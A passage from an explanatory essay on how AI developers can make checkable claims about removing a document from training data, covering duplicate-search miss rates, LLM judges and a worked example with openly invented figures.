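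The language model they used as a judge also made errors. In the sample that the researchers labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. It missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training text posed a more general version of the test problem, about half its miss rate for such pairs from CodeForces. These rates cover only the judging step. Duplicates that the embeddings ranked too low never reached the judge, so the miss rate of the whole search is unknown and presumably higher.

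Tools that tolerate small changes in wording can search more of the data. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search of trillions of tokens that accepts similar words in place of the originals. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only this kind of search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several overlapped in meaning. However, the search matches runs of about ten tokens, so it could miss a freer retelling.

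### A claim that an auditor can check

"We excluded the rye cracker page from training" could be a file claim, a copy claim or a content claim. A developer that had done the work could instead write something like this, with real figures in place of these invented ones:

> We removed every document that contained a 50-token passage within five token edits of any passage on the rye cracker page. We also searched all our training data for paraphrases and for translations into six languages, by having a language model judge the 500 texts closest in meaning to each passage. In a trial with 200 planted rewordings, this search missed 18. A version of the model without refusal training correctly answered 31 of 100 open questions about the recipe, compared with 29 for a model of the same size trained without any related texts. After the same further training on other recipes, the two models correctly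 answered 33 and 31.

The search for rewordings covers texts that fall outside the opening sentence's rule for what counts as the same text, such as the newspaper column. It missed 9% of the planted texts, but with only 200 trials the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. At a 9% miss rate, if the search found and removed 30 rewordings, about three more probably remain, since 30 is 91% of 33. This estimate assumes the planted texts were as hard to find as real ones. Rewordings by a language model may be easier to find, so the developer should also plant some that people wrote.

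The comparison between 31 and 29 suggests that any texts the search missed taught the model little, but it is rough, because with 100 questions even a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 31 correct answers also matter on their own. If the document were hazardous, a user could benefit from them wherever the model had learned them, and the developer would need to check whether they included the dangerous parts.

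A developer can't publish the passages and questions for a hazardous document, so readers would have to rely on an auditor who had seen them. The developer can publish the rule, the search method, the miss rate and the scores. A developer that hasn't measured its miss rate or tested the model can still say it deleted the files on its list, as long as it claims no more than that.
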